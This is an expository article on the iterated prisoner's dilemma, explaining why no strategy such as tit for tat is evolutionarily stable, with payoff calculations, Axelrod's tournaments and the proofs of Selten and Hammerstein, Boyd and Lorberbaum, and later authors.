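# Why the iterated prisoner's dilemma has no evolutionarily stable strategy, and how evolution moves between equilibria instead

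## The iterated game, its strategies and the tests of evolutionary stability

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. No strategy for this game is evolutionarily stable, because whichever strategy a whole population uses, some different strategy can appear in small numbers and do just as well. García and van Veelen (2016) showed in *In and out of equilibrium I* that when the game is likely enough to continue, this different strategy can also give a third strategy an advantage, so the population can leave any equilibrium.

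The result belongs to evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread through a population according to the payoffs they earn, whether or not anyone chose them by reasoning. The prisoner's dilemma is older than the field. In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). The repeated game has since become the standard model of how selfish individuals might come to cooperate when they expect to meet again.

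### One round and many rounds

In a single round, each player cooperates or defects without seeing the other's move. Two cooperators receive R each and two defectors receive P each. When only one player defects, the defector receives T and the cooperator S. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if T > R > P > S. *No strategy can win in the repeated prisoner's dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) uses T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 in its simulations. With these values, defection earns 4 rather than 3 against a cooperator and 1 rather than 0 against a defector, so it is the better move either way. Yet two players who both defect get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Some authors also require R to be at least the average of T and S, so that players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other. Here that average is 2, so the condition holds.

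In theory, players who know how many rounds they will play defect in every one. If both know that round 100 is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, since nobody can retaliate afterwards. Round 99 then has no influence on what follows, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Cooperation needs an uncertain end, so the usual model includes a continuation probability δ, the chance that another round follows the present one. The expected number of rounds is then 1/(1 − δ), which is four when δ = 0.75.

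Let π_t be what a player earns in round t. The game reaches round t with probability δ^(t−1), so the expected total is the sum of δ^(t−1) π_t over all rounds. Multiplying by 1 − δ turns this total into an average per round:

V(A, B) = (1 − δ) Σ δ^(t−1) π_t

V(A, B) is the payoff of strategy A when it plays against strategy B. At δ = 0.75, the first round carries 0.25 of the total weight, the second 0.1875, and later rounds progressively less. *Repeated games with partner choice* (Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues, 2025) shows that in a large population where pairs keep breaking up and re-forming, the shares of pairs in their first, second and later rounds settle at exactly these weights. V is therefore also the average payoff, at any given moment, of A players paired with B players. δ can also be treated as a discount on future payoffs. John Nash had already pointed out, in comments on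 a draft of Flood's report, that a fixed chance of ending and a fixed rate of interest are equivalent.

### What a strategy contains

A history is the complete list of both players' moves so far. García and van Veelen define a strategy as any function that assigns a move, cooperate or defect, to every possible history, including the empty one before the first round. There is one possible history before round one, four before round two and sixteen before round three, so a strategy for the first three rounds alone consists of 21 instructions. There are infinitely many strategies for an unlimited number of rounds, including some that no computer could carry out.

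Most of these instructions never come into use. When two players who always open with cooperation and answer cooperation with cooperation meet, only one of the sixteen histories before round three can occur, the one with four cooperative moves. The other fifteen still have moves attached to them. Those moves are part of the strategy, and they decide what happens if a different kind of opponent turns up. Two players can therefore behave identically for as long as they meet each other and still be playing different strategies, which is the fact on which the whole problem of stability turns. (Some instructions cannot matter against any opponent, because they apply only after the player has broken its own rule. As long as nobody makes mistakes, strategies that differ only in these can count as one.)

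Much of the literature relies on a few simple strategies. ALLC cooperates in every round and ALLD defects in every round. Tit for tat (TFT) cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move; suspicious tit for tat (STFT) does the same but opens with a defection. All four respond at most to the opponent's previous move, so each needs only three instructions: how to open, how to answer cooperation and how to answer defection. *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation* (García and Traulsen, 2012) writes these instructions as three binary digits, which gives eight possible strategies. ALLC and TFT differ only in the digit for answering defection, and ALLD and STFT differ only in the digit for answering cooperation.

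Tit for two tats (TF2T) defects only if the other player defected in both of the last two rounds, so it needs a longer memory than TFT. Win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) opens with cooperation, then cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise. Equivalently, a WSLS player repeats its move after earning T or R and switches after earning P or S, which gives the strategy its name. WSLS, ALLC, ALLD, TFT and STFT are all memory-one strategies, meaning that each move depends only on what both players did in the last round. Memory-one strategies may also randomise, in which case five probabilities describe them, one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round.

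The strategies differ in how well they do against ALLD, which always defects. TFT loses the first round and defects from then on, for a payoff of 0.75. TF2T loses the first two rounds before it starts defecting, and gets about 0.56. WSLS returns to cooperation after every mutual defection, so ALLD exploits it in every other round and it gets about 0.43.

The table below gives the payoffs for TFT, ALLC and ALLD at δ = 0.75. Each row shows what that strategy earns.

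| | against TFT | against ALLC | against ALLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | 3 | 3 | 0.75 |
| ALLC | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| ALLD | 1.75 | 4 | 1 |

The entry of 1.75 comes from one round of exploitation followed by mutual defection, which gives a quarter of 4 plus three quarters of 1. ALLD outscores any TFT player it meets, by 1.75 to 0.75. But stability depends on comparing ALLD's 1.75 with the 3 that a TFT player earns against another TFT player.

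### Nash equilibrium and the folk theorem

A strategy A is a Nash equilibrium, in the sense needed here, if no other strategy is a better reply to it:

V(A, A) ≥ V(B, A) for every strategy B

Robert Axelrod, the political scientist who made TFT famous, called the same condition "collective stability" (Kuhn 2025, *Stability Concepts in Evolutionary Games*). ALLD meets it at any δ, because no strategy can average more than 1 against constant defection. Some cooperative strategies also meet it when δ is high enough. The easiest to check is GRIM, which cooperates until someone defects and then defects forever. A player who defects against GRIM gets 4 in that round and at most 1 in each later round, so their average from that point is at most 4(1 − δ) + δ. This is no more than 3, the payoff from mutual cooperation, when δ is at least 1/3. At δ = 0.75, defecting averages at most 1.75 while cooperating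 averages 3, so no opponent can do better by defecting.

So the same game has an equilibrium with full cooperation and one with none, and the folk theorem shows that it has a great many in between. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, state the theorem in terms of the minimax payoff, the lowest payoff to which an opponent can hold a player who replies as well as possible. In the prisoner's dilemma this is P, because a player who faces constant defection can always defect too. If some pattern of moves would give both players average payoffs above P, and δ is close enough to 1, then some Nash equilibrium yields exactly those payoffs.

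The proof is short. Let both players follow a pattern of moves that produces the payoffs in question. If one of them departs from it, the other holds that player to the minimax payoff for the rest of the game. A departure brings a gain in one round and a loss in all the later ones, and with δ near 1 the loss is larger. (For some payoffs the players need a public random signal to coordinate on; without it they can still come as close as they like by switching between patterns over time.)

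Maskin (2009), in *Evolution, Cooperation, and Repeated Games*, describes a strategy called ALT, which alternates between cooperation and defection (C, D, C, D) until someone breaks the pattern, then defects forever. With the payoffs above, two ALT players earn about 2.14 each. A player who defects in a round meant for cooperation gets 1.75 from then on, so ALT is an equilibrium, though an inefficient one. Longer runs of defection lower the payoff further. Cooperating in one round out of three yields about 1.86 and is still an equilibrium at δ = 0.75. Cooperating in one out of four yields about 1.73, less than the 1.75 from cheating, so it is an equilibrium only at a higher δ. As δ approaches 1, equilibria of this kind can have payoffs arbitrarily close to those of ALLD.

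The theory gives no reason to expect one of these equilibria over another. A researcher who observes full cooperation, no cooperation, or a cycle with cooperation in one round out of seven can call any of them equilibrium behaviour, and Maskin calls the theory "practically unfalsifiable". Evolution was attractive because it might narrow the possibilities. If new strategies could disrupt some equilibria more easily than others, biological or cultural selection would favour the ones that were harder to disrupt. There was also some hope that selection would favour cooperation, since populations that cooperate are better off.

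### Strategies in a population

The evolutionary model replaces the two reasoning players with a very large population. Each member carries a strategy, chance pairs them up to play the iterated game, and those who earn more leave more offspring or attract more imitators. Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker gave the standard formal version in 1978, now known as the replicator dynamics. If x_i is the share of strategy i, f_i its average payoff in the current population and f̄ the average payoff of everyone, then

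dx_i/dt = x_i (f_i − f̄)

A strategy's share of the population grows when it earns more than the average and shrinks when it earns less. If 90 per cent of the population plays TFT and 10 per cent plays ALLD, a TFT player earns 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 2.775 and an ALLD player earns 0.9 × 1.75 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.675, so ALLD declines. If only 10 per cent plays TFT, TFT declines because its players seldom meet each other. TFT takes over when its initial share is above one sixth, and ALLD takes over when that share is lower, so each strategy can resist invasion by the other once it is common.

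The case for cooperation can look stronger if players care only about their long-run average payoff, as in Maskin's account, where δ is in effect equal to 1. When a few GRIM players enter a population of ALLD, each loses something in the first round against a defector, but one round has no effect on an infinitely long average. They therefore do as well as the defectors against defectors and much better among themselves, so they spread however few they are. At δ = 0.75, the first round carries a quarter of the weight. GRIM earns exactly what TFT earns in these encounters, so it must reach the same threshold of one sixth before it can grow, and a lone GRIM mutant fails.

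Unlike the pairs of strategies discussed so far, TFT and ALLC earn equal payoffs. In a population of only these two, everyone always cooperates and earns 3, so the replicator equation leaves their shares unchanged. ALLC is a neutral mutant of TFT, meaning a different strategy that earns exactly what the resident (the strategy nearly everyone plays) earns when only the two are present. In a finite population, its share will change by chance, a process called neutral drift. The tests of stability differ mainly in how they treat neutral mutants.

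### Evolutionary and neutral stability

John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, in 1973, in work on why animals of the same species so rarely fight to the death. The reasoning in Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, starts from a population in which nearly everyone plays A and a small share ε plays a mutant strategy B. The average payoffs are

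resident: (1 − ε) V(A, A) + ε V(A, B)

mutant: (1 − ε) V(B, A) + ε V(B, B)

When ε is very small the first term on each line settles the matter, because almost every encounter is with a resident. Only if those terms are equal do the rare encounters with mutants count. A is therefore an ESS if, for every different strategy B, either

V(A, A) > V(B, A), or V(A, A) = V(B, A) and V(A, B) > V(B, B)

A strategy is evolutionarily stable if any mutant does worse than the residents against residents, or does equally well against residents but worse than them against other mutants. *Observations on Cooperation* (2020) equivalently defines it as a Nash equilibrium strategy that earns more against any other best reply than that reply earns against itself. Under either definition, residents do strictly better than mutants as long as the mutants stay below a critical share of the population, which the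 review *Evolutionary games on graphs* calls the invasion barrier. For TFT facing ALLD in the running example, the barrier is an ALLD share of five sixths.

Defection is an ESS in the prisoner's dilemma played once. Against a defector, defection earns 1 and cooperation earns 0, so defection passes the first comparison and the second is not needed. Defection is also a strict Nash equilibrium, meaning that every alternative does strictly worse against it. *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (2026) proves that under the replicator dynamics, a population at a strict Nash equilibrium returns to it exponentially fast after any small disturbance.

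Maynard Smith's own example illustrates the second comparison. Two animals display at each other, the one prepared to go on longer wins a prize worth v, and each loses an amount equal to the length of the contest. No fixed length is an ESS. The stable strategy is to draw the length at random from an exponential distribution with mean v. Every fixed length m earns the same against this strategy as the strategy earns against itself, so the first comparison is always a tie. The second comparison favours the random strategy, because against an opponent who always persists for m, it earns 2v e^(−m/v) − 3v/2 + m more than another such opponent would, and this margin never falls below about 0.19v. Mutants that tie against the resident strategy therefore cannot invade if they do badly enough against each other.

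In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, two strategies often earn the same against each other as against themselves. If A is TFT and B is ALLC, all four payoffs in the definition are 3, so both comparisons are ties and TFT fails the test. ALLD is stable when the game lasts one round, but it also fails once the game can continue. STFT always defects against ALLD and against itself, so all four payoffs are 1. Such double ties were a marginal concern in 1974. In an appendix to Maynard Smith's paper that year, J. Haigh showed that games with two pure strategies always have an ESS, which is true except when there is a double tie. Games with three strategies may have none, and a simulated population playing one such game cycled without settling. But every game that Maynard Smith and his colleagues had by then considered as a model of a biological process had at least one ESS.

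The obvious way to accommodate double ties is to let them pass. A is a neutrally stable strategy, or NSS, if for every B either

V(A, A) > V(B, A), or V(A, A) = V(B, A) and V(A, B) ≥ V(B, B)

The definition of an NSS differs from that of an ESS only in its final inequality, which is ≥ instead of >. A rare mutant can therefore do as well as the resident, but not better. Every ESS is an NSS and every NSS is a Nash equilibrium, but neither statement holds in reverse. Under the replicator dynamics, a population at an ESS returns to it after a small disturbance, while a population at an NSS is only guaranteed to stay nearby. If the disturbance consists of neutral mutants, selection does not remove them.

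Neutral stability is also called weak evolutionary stability (van Veelen, 2012, *Robustness against indirect invasions*), and some authors drop the "weak". When Maskin describes ALT as evolutionarily stable, he means that no mutant performs better than it, which is the condition for an NSS. ALT meets this condition because a mutant that breaks the alternating pattern earns less against ALT, and one that keeps to it earns the same. The weaker test therefore does not rule out the wasteful equilibria of the folk theorem. The stricter test rules out ALT, since a mutant that alternates in the same way but never punishes a break earns the same as ALT, both against ALT and against the mutant itself. However, the stricter test also rules out the efficient strategies.

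## The claim that tit for tat is evolutionarily stable

In the most influential early work on the iterated game, published in *Science* in 1981, Robert Axelrod and the evolutionary biologist William Hamilton argued that TFT passes Maynard Smith's test. They claimed that no mutant can invade a population playing TFT if its members are likely enough to meet again. They drew on two computer tournaments, a simulation of selection among the competing programs, and a mathematical argument. The mathematical argument is sound, but it establishes a weaker condition than evolutionary stability.

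### Two tournaments and a thousand generations

In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod (1984) describes asking game theorists for programs to play the iterated prisoner's dilemma. He received fourteen, from economists, psychologists, sociologists, political scientists and mathematicians. He added a program that moved at random and ran a round robin with games of 200 rounds and payoffs of T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. TFT, submitted by Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto, was the simplest entry and won with an average of 504 points a game. Unbroken mutual cooperation would have earned each player 600.

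Axelrod circulated the results and invited entries for a second tournament. He received 62 from six countries, mostly from computer hobbyists, and varied the length of the games between 63 and 308 rounds. The entrants knew that TFT had won the first tournament, and some designed programs to improve on it or to exploit forgiving opponents. Rapoport resubmitted TFT, and it won again.

TFT cannot outscore any single opponent, because it never defects more often than the opponent does. It won by scoring highly with the many programs that cooperated with it, while losing little to the rest. A different set of entries might have produced a different winner. Axelrod calculated that TF2T, which nobody had entered in the first tournament, would have averaged 532 points there and finished ahead of TFT. To test how much the second tournament's result depended on its entries, he constructed six hypothetical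 tournaments, each giving much more weight to one part of the field. TFT won five of them and came second in the other.

He then used the second tournament to simulate evolution. Each program began with the same share of a population, and its share in the next generation was proportional to its current share multiplied by its average score against the current population. This is a discrete-time version of the replicator dynamics. The eleven lowest-ranked programs shrank to half their initial size within five generations, and by the fiftieth the bottom third had almost vanished. A program called Harrington, the only one in the top fifteen that would ever defect first, grew for about two hundred generations at the expense of weaker programs. As those died out, Harrington declined too, and it was extinct by generation 1,000. TFT led throughout and was still growing fastest at the end.

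The simulation introduced no new strategies, as Axelrod pointed out, so it could not test whether a population of TFT players would withstand a mutant. Selection in such a simulation can also remove the exploiters and still leave TFT as one of several cooperative strategies, because programs that never defect first all earn R with one another, and their shares stop changing once only they remain.

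### The threshold for resisting invasion

To argue that TFT is stable, Axelrod supposed that everyone already played it and asked whether a single player could gain by playing a different strategy. Earlier authors had usually compared a few simple strategies, but he wanted a result that covered every possible strategy. TFT's short memory makes this feasible.

In each round, a player faces a TFT that will either cooperate or defect. The best move in each situation is the same whenever that situation comes up, because nothing earlier affects what TFT does next. So there are only three candidates for a best reply. The first is to cooperate in every round and earn R. The second is to defect in every round. The third is to alternate between defection and cooperation, cooperating when TFT retaliates so that it cooperates again, and then defecting once more.

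Constant defection earns T once and P from then on. It does no better than mutual cooperation if

(1 − δ)T + δP ≤ R, which rearranges to δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

Alternation earns T, S, T, S and so on, for an average of (T + δS)/(1 + δ). It does no better than mutual cooperation if

(T + δS)/(1 + δ) ≤ R, which rearranges to δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S)

If δ is at least as large as both fractions, no strategy can earn more than R against TFT. If δ is smaller than either fraction, one of these two deviations earns more than R.

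With T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, both fractions are 1/3, so TFT passes even when pairs play only one and a half rounds on average. At δ = 0.75, alternation earns about 2.29 against TFT, which is more than constant defection earns but well below the 3 from mutual cooperation. With Axelrod's payoffs, the fractions are 1/2 for constant defection and 2/3 for alternation. When δ is between these values, a player gains by alternating but not by always defecting. Alternation can succeed because TFT cooperates again as soon as its opponent does. GRIM never returns to cooperation after a defection, so alternating against it has no advantage over constant defection, and GRIM needs only δ ≥ 1/2.

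A lone mutant cannot invade ALLD either, at any δ, so this test alone gives TFT no advantage over defection. Axelrod found an advantage by considering mutants that arrive in a cluster and therefore meet each other more often than they would by chance. Suppose that TFT players enter a population of defectors and play a share p of their games with one another. At δ = 0.75 they earn 3p + 0.75(1 − p), which exceeds the defectors' payoff of 1 when p is above 1/9. Clustering does not help defectors invade a TFT population. No strategy can average more than R against its own kind, so a cluster would have to earn more than R against TFT, which is impossible when δ is above the threshold. Cooperation based on TFT could therefore invade a population of defectors and, once common, keep them out.

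### Collective and evolutionary stability

The argument shows that TFT is collectively stable, meaning it is a Nash equilibrium. Axelrod imagined one mutant in a very large population, so the mutant never met another of its kind, and he left out payoffs earned against mutants.

Maynard Smith's test does use those payoffs when the first comparison is a tie. Axelrod knew that his definition was different, and explained in a note that he had changed it to simplify the proofs. But the note adds that the two definitions are equivalent for any "nice" strategy, meaning one that never defects first. The book's chapter on biology, written with Hamilton, cites the definition of an ESS from Maynard Smith and Price, and a note to it describes tit-for-tat cooperation as "evolutionarily stable if and only if w is sufficiently high". (Axelrod's w is the continuation probability δ.)

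Every ESS is collectively stable, but a nice strategy can be collectively stable without being an ESS. TFT is an example, because ALLC does as well against TFT as TFT does against itself, and TFT does no better against ALLC than ALLC does against itself. These ties hold at every δ, so raising δ does not make TFT an ESS.

### Selten and Hammerstein's objection

The economist Reinhard Selten and the biologist Peter Hammerstein raised this problem in 1984, the year Axelrod's book appeared. They were writing a short response to Maynard Smith's article on game theory and behaviour in *The Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. They identified gaps in two arguments, one about evolutionarily stable learning rules and the other about TFT.

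Bendor and Swistak (1998) argue in *Evolutionary Equilibria* that TFT is not evolutionarily stable because TF2T can enter a population of TFT players without dying out. Everyone cooperates with everyone, so all players score the same. Every other nice strategy is also a neutral mutant of TFT, and there are infinitely many of these, including ALLC and GRIM.

The objection had a precedent in Selten's *Evolutionary stability in extensive two-person games* (1983), which extended the idea of an ESS to games of successive decisions and gave an example of a game without one. Instructions that are never used can rule out an ESS even in a prisoner's dilemma of exactly two rounds. In equilibrium both players defect twice, so neither has to respond to cooperation. A mutant that would answer first-round cooperation with cooperation in round two therefore behaves just like a resident, towards both residents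 and other mutants. All four payoffs are then equal and the strict test fails, so adding a single round to the one-shot game is enough to deprive it of any ESS. TFT likewise has an instruction for answering defection that it never uses when it plays against itself.

The difference between ALLC and TFT players cannot be observed while everyone cooperates, but it matters as soon as a defector arrives. At δ = 0.75, a rare ALLD player earns 4 against ALLC and 1.75 against TFT, so defectors earn more than cooperators once ALLC makes up over 5/9 of the population. Selection does not keep ALLC below that level while everyone cooperates.

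Neutral mutants are also likely to appear often. TFT players never need to retaliate against one another, and Bendor and Swistak note that unused abilities may decay. Where strategies spread by imitation, newcomers can see what others do, but not what they would do in circumstances that have not arisen. Someone who watches two TFT players cooperate could just as well conclude that they are playing ALLC, and so become a neutral mutant while trying to copy them.

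Axelrod came close to the same point in a list of open questions. He suggested that if having the ability to retaliate lowered a player's payoff, and nearly everyone was nice, players might do better without it. He thought this could help explain why the ability sometimes atrophies. Under those conditions, a mutant that cannot retaliate would score slightly higher than TFT, so TFT would not even be collectively stable. Selten and Hammerstein's objection holds even if the ability does not lower payoffs, and later proofs extended it to every strategy in the iterated game.

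### What survives of the claim

For any δ above 1/3, mutants that would ever defect against TFT earn less than 3, and selection removes them while they are rare. Mutants that always cooperate with TFT also cooperate with each other, because they respond to the same unbroken record of cooperation, so selection leaves their share unchanged. No mutant does better than TFT, so TFT is neutrally stable. Bendor and Swistak later based a partial defence of Axelrod on this weaker kind of stability.

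TFT is neutrally stable only if δ is strictly above the threshold. At exactly 1/3, TFT is still collectively stable, but ALLD earns 3 against it, the same as TFT earns against itself. Against a defector, another defector earns 1 while a TFT player earns only 1/3, so a few defectors could invade a TFT population even though it passes Axelrod's test.

TFT is also typically one of many strategies that resist invasion in Axelrod's sense. His general theorem shows that a strategy is collectively stable if it defects whenever the opponent's accumulated score has grown too large. At other times it may cooperate or defect, which leaves room for many strategies. Yet the economist Ken Binmore, reviewing Axelrod's later book *The Complexity of Cooperation*, quotes a popular science writer who believed that TFT was the only strategy known to resist all invaders. The idea that cooperation could be an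 equilibrium was not new either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nash had already observed in his comments on Flood's report that GRIM is an equilibrium of the indefinitely repeated game. Axelrod and Hamilton's contribution was to bring such reasoning into evolutionary biology, with an exact threshold for a very simple strategy and evidence that it did well against a wide range of opponents.

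The objection affects what one can expect after TFT has taken over, but not that evidence, which concerns TFT's performance in mixed populations. Axelrod valued collective stability because a whole population could keep using a strategy in the long run only if the strategy had this property. He was right that the property is necessary, but it is not sufficient. TFT is collectively stable and can still be replaced, because a population can go on cooperating in every round while fewer and fewer of its members would retaliate against a defector.

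## Proofs that no strategy passes the test

Every deterministic strategy shares TFT's weakness, and the proof is short. Later proofs covered strategies that randomise, and one of them addressed the harder question of what happens to the resident when several kinds of mutant are present at once.

### Changing an instruction that never comes up

*In and out of Equilibrium II* (van Veelen and García, 2012) defines play round by round. In each round, both strategies assign a move to the history so far, and those moves are added to the history used in the next round. If A is deterministic, two A players therefore always produce the same sequence of moves.

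Now take a history outside that sequence, one that an opponent could bring about by making an unexpected move. Let B be the strategy that makes the opposite move at this history and agrees with A everywhere else. When B meets A, both make A's opening move. They then face a history from A's own sequence, where B has the same instruction as A, and the same holds in every later round. Two B players also follow A's sequence. Nobody ever reaches the altered instruction, so

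V(A, A) = V(B, A) = V(A, B) = V(B, B)

Both comparisons in Maynard Smith's test are ties, so A is not an ESS.

For TFT, B could ignore a defection in round one but otherwise copy the opponent's last move. No TFT player defects in round one, so residents and mutants always cooperate and everyone earns 3. For ALLD, B could cooperate in round two if the opponent cooperated in round one, and defect otherwise. No one in a population of defectors cooperates in round one, so B always defects too and everyone earns 1.

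There are a huge number of such mutants. If strategies that no opponent could tell apart count as one, a strategy for three rounds has seven instructions: one for the first round, two for the second and four for the third. Only three of these are used when the strategy plays itself. The other four can take any values, so 16 versions behave identically among themselves, and each has 15 neutral mutants. Over ten rounds, 1,013 of the 1,023 instructions can vary in this way.

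The proof does not use the payoffs T, R, P and S, so it works for any finite game that the same players repeat, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. It does not require a high δ either, because any chance of a second round is enough. A one-shot game has no unused history after which a mutant could behave differently, so defection can be an ESS there. Van Veelen and García credit the result for pure strategies (those that never randomise) to Selten and Hammerstein, whose objection to TFT was an instance of it.

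A defender of TFT might not be very troubled by this, because neutral mutants have no advantage and their share is as likely to drift down as up.

### A third strategy that breaks the tie

Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, argued that the resident's position is worse than that. Their two-page paper in *Nature* considers a population in which several rare strategies are present alongside a common one. Suppose that A is the resident, B is a neutral mutant and C is some third strategy, with shares x_A, x_B and x_C. A's average payoff exceeds B's by

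x_A [V(A, A) − V(B, A)] + x_B [V(A, B) − V(B, B)] + x_C [V(A, C) − V(B, C)]

Because B is neutral, the first two brackets are zero, so whether A or B earns more depends only on how each does against C, however rare C is.

The example uses TFT as the resident, TF2T as the neutral mutant and STFT as the third strategy. TFT and TF2T always cooperate with each other, but STFT opens with a defection. TFT retaliates in round two, just as STFT returns to cooperation, and the two then take turns defecting, so TFT's payoffs are 0, 4, 0, 4 and so on. TF2T ignores a single defection, so it receives 0 in the first round and 3 in every later round. The table below lists the average payoffs at δ = 0.75, and each row again shows what that strategy earns.

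| | against TFT | against TF2T | against STFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | 3 | 3 | 1.71 |
| TF2T | 3 | 3 | 2.25 |
| STFT | 2.29 | 3.25 | 1 |

TF2T does better than TFT against STFT whenever δ is above (T − R)/(R − S), or 1/3 with these payoffs. This is one of the two thresholds that TFT must meet to be a Nash equilibrium in the first place, so wherever TFT is safely an equilibrium, TF2T has this advantage. The margin can be narrow. With Axelrod's payoffs, where T is 5, TFT earns 2.14 against STFT at δ = 0.75 and TF2T earns 2.25. (The review by Brembs (1996), in *Chaos, cheating and cooperation*, attributes TFT's lower score to its defecting together with STFT, but the two never defect in the same round.)

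In a population with 2 per cent STFT, TF2T earns about 0.011 more per round than TFT. This small advantage lasts only as long as STFT does, and selection removes STFT because it earns 2.29 against TFT while the residents earn 3. If STFT appears once, at 2 per cent, and then dies out under the replicator dynamics, the ratio of TF2T to TFT rises by only about 1.5 per cent in total. The example therefore depends on mutation reintroducing STFT repeatedly, so that the small gains accumulate. Once TF2T makes up more than about 74 per cent of the population, STFT earns more than 3 and spreads without further mutation.

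TFT would have the advantage if the third strategy were ALLD, against which TFT earns 0.75 and TF2T earns 0.56. If both ALLD and STFT keep appearing, TF2T gains on TFT only while ALLD is less than about 2.9 times as common as STFT. What happens to the resident therefore depends on which mutants appear and how often, as well as on its own merits. Boyd and Lorberbaum showed that no pure strategy is safe against every possible mix of mutants.

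### Why no pure strategy is best against everyone

ALLD has the same problem. TFT and ALLC both open with cooperation, so a player who defects in round one cannot yet tell which of them the opponent is playing, and no move in round two is best against both. Continued defection is better against ALLC, earning 4 a round instead of 3. Against TFT, it earns only 1 a round, while accepting 0 in round two to restore mutual cooperation earns an average of 2.25 from round two on.

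STFT is a neutral mutant of ALLD that cooperates after its opponent cooperates, where ALLD would defect. It earns 2.29 against TFT, where ALLD earns 1.75, and 3.25 against ALLC, where ALLD earns 4. In a population of defectors, STFT will therefore increase relative to ALLD if TFT keeps appearing, and decrease relative to it if ALLC does.

The same approach works for any pure strategy A. Two A players never meet an opponent who opens with the move A doesn't open with, so a neutral mutant can respond to that opening in any way, whereas A's round-two move is fixed. Two opponents can both open this way and play identically in round two, but differ from round three on. The "rewarder of cooperation" then cooperates only with players who cooperated in round two, and the "rewarder of defection" only with players who defected in round two. A must make its round-two move before it can tell the two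 apart, so it makes the wrong move against one of them.

If A's move is to defect, it does badly against the rewarder of cooperation, earning at most P in every round from the third onward. A neutral mutant that cooperates from round two onward earns R in those rounds. It pays for this in round two, where cooperation costs T − R if the opponent cooperates in that round and P − S if the opponent defects. The later gain outweighs the cost if

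(1 − δ)(T − R) < δ(R − P), which rearranges to δ > (T − R)/(T − P)

when the opponent cooperates in round two, or if

(1 − δ)(P − S) < δ(R − P), which rearranges to δ > (P − S)/(R − S)

when the opponent defects. Only one suitable opponent has to exist, so it is enough for δ to exceed the smaller of the two fractions. Brembs gives exactly this as the condition for Boyd and Lorberbaum's theorem. If A's move in round two is to cooperate, the rewarder of defection serves as the third strategy, and no condition on δ is necessary, since the mutant earns more than A both in round two and afterwards.

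In the running example both fractions are 1/3. With Axelrod's payoffs they are 1/2 and 1/3, so the theorem again applies above 1/3. This condition is sufficient, and a more generous third strategy lowers the threshold. Suppose the rewarder of cooperation keeps cooperating even with a player who exploits it from round three. With the running payoffs, the neutral mutant can then collect 4 rather than 3 in each later round. It risks losing 1 once to gain 3 in every later round, which is worthwhile whenever δ is above 1/4.

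When δ is 1/4 or less, however, a pair plays at most one and a third rounds on average, and no future reward can make up for the loss from cooperating now. Defection is then the best move against every possible opponent, so no third strategy can give a neutral mutant an advantage over ALLD. But ALLD still has neutral mutants, so it fails Maynard Smith's strict test.

### Mixtures and strategies that randomise

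Boyd and Lorberbaum's theorem left open whether a blend of several strategies, or a strategy that chooses its moves by chance, could be stable. Farrell and Ware's *Evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma* (1989) answers part of this question by extending the theorem to any mixture of finitely many pure strategies.

A finite mixture of strategies cannot produce every possible history. If a population contains ten pure strategies, each of them meets at most ten different sequences of opposing moves. But there are 16 possible sequences over four rounds, so by round five every strategy has an instruction that is never used. If a copy that differs only in that instruction replaces one of the ten, no strategy's moves or payoff change. Adding strategies postpones the round by which an unused instruction must appear, but every finite mixture has one.

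A third strategy can also destabilize a mixture. Suppose half the population plays TFT and half plays TF2T. Against STFT, the mixture averages 1.98 while TF2T earns 2.25, and against ALLD, the mixture averages 0.66 while TFT earns 0.75. If either mutant keeps appearing, one component therefore does better than the mixture, and selection doesn't restore the original shares because TFT and TF2T both still earn 3 against the residents. In general, if two components behave differently towards some opponent, it is possible to construct an opponent that rewards one more than the other.

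Brembs reports that in 1994 Jeffrey Lorberbaum extended the proof of instability to the remaining strategies, those that choose their moves at random. These need a separate argument because they may have no unused instructions. If a player cooperates with a probability strictly between 0 and 1 in every situation, any history can occur, so the earlier method of altering a move that never comes up doesn't work.

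If a strategy ever makes a move with certainty, at a point that can arise when it plays itself, the earlier argument still applies. The opposite move never occurs at that point between residents, so a mutant can respond to it differently without changing any payoffs. The remaining strategies randomise at every point, and they also fail Maynard Smith's test. For such a strategy to be a Nash equilibrium, both moves must be equally good every time, since otherwise a player could gain by dropping the worse one. Every strategy, including GRIM, therefore earns the same against it. But two GRIM players earn R with each other, and when δ is above (T − R)/(T − P), a resident earns less than R on average against GRIM because it might defect. GRIM mutants therefore do as well as residents against residents, and better than residents against GRIM.

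One example is a strategy that cooperates with probability 2/3 after the opponent cooperated and 2/9 after the opponent defected. With the running payoffs, cooperating against it lowers a player's payoff in the current round by 1. It also raises the chance that the strategy cooperates in the next round by 4/9, and that cooperation is worth 3, so the expected gain is 0.75 × 4/9 × 3 = 1. The loss and the expected gain cancel, so a player's payoff against this strategy doesn't depend on how they play. If the strategy also opens with cooperation two times out of three, every strategy earns 2 against it. As the resident, it also earns 2 against GRIM, but GRIM earns 3 against itself. The resident therefore fails even the test for an NSS, which the deterministic TFT passes.

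This applies to players who randomise on purpose. But Boyd showed in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* that some pure strategies can pass the test when all players, including mutants, sometimes make mistakes they cannot avoid.

### Three tests under similar names

The claim that the iterated game has no ESS does not always mean the same thing. Van Veelen and García cite Selten and Hammerstein for it, while Brembs cites Boyd and Lorberbaum. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) describes an early result that no pure strategy is stable if there can be several kinds of mutants at once.

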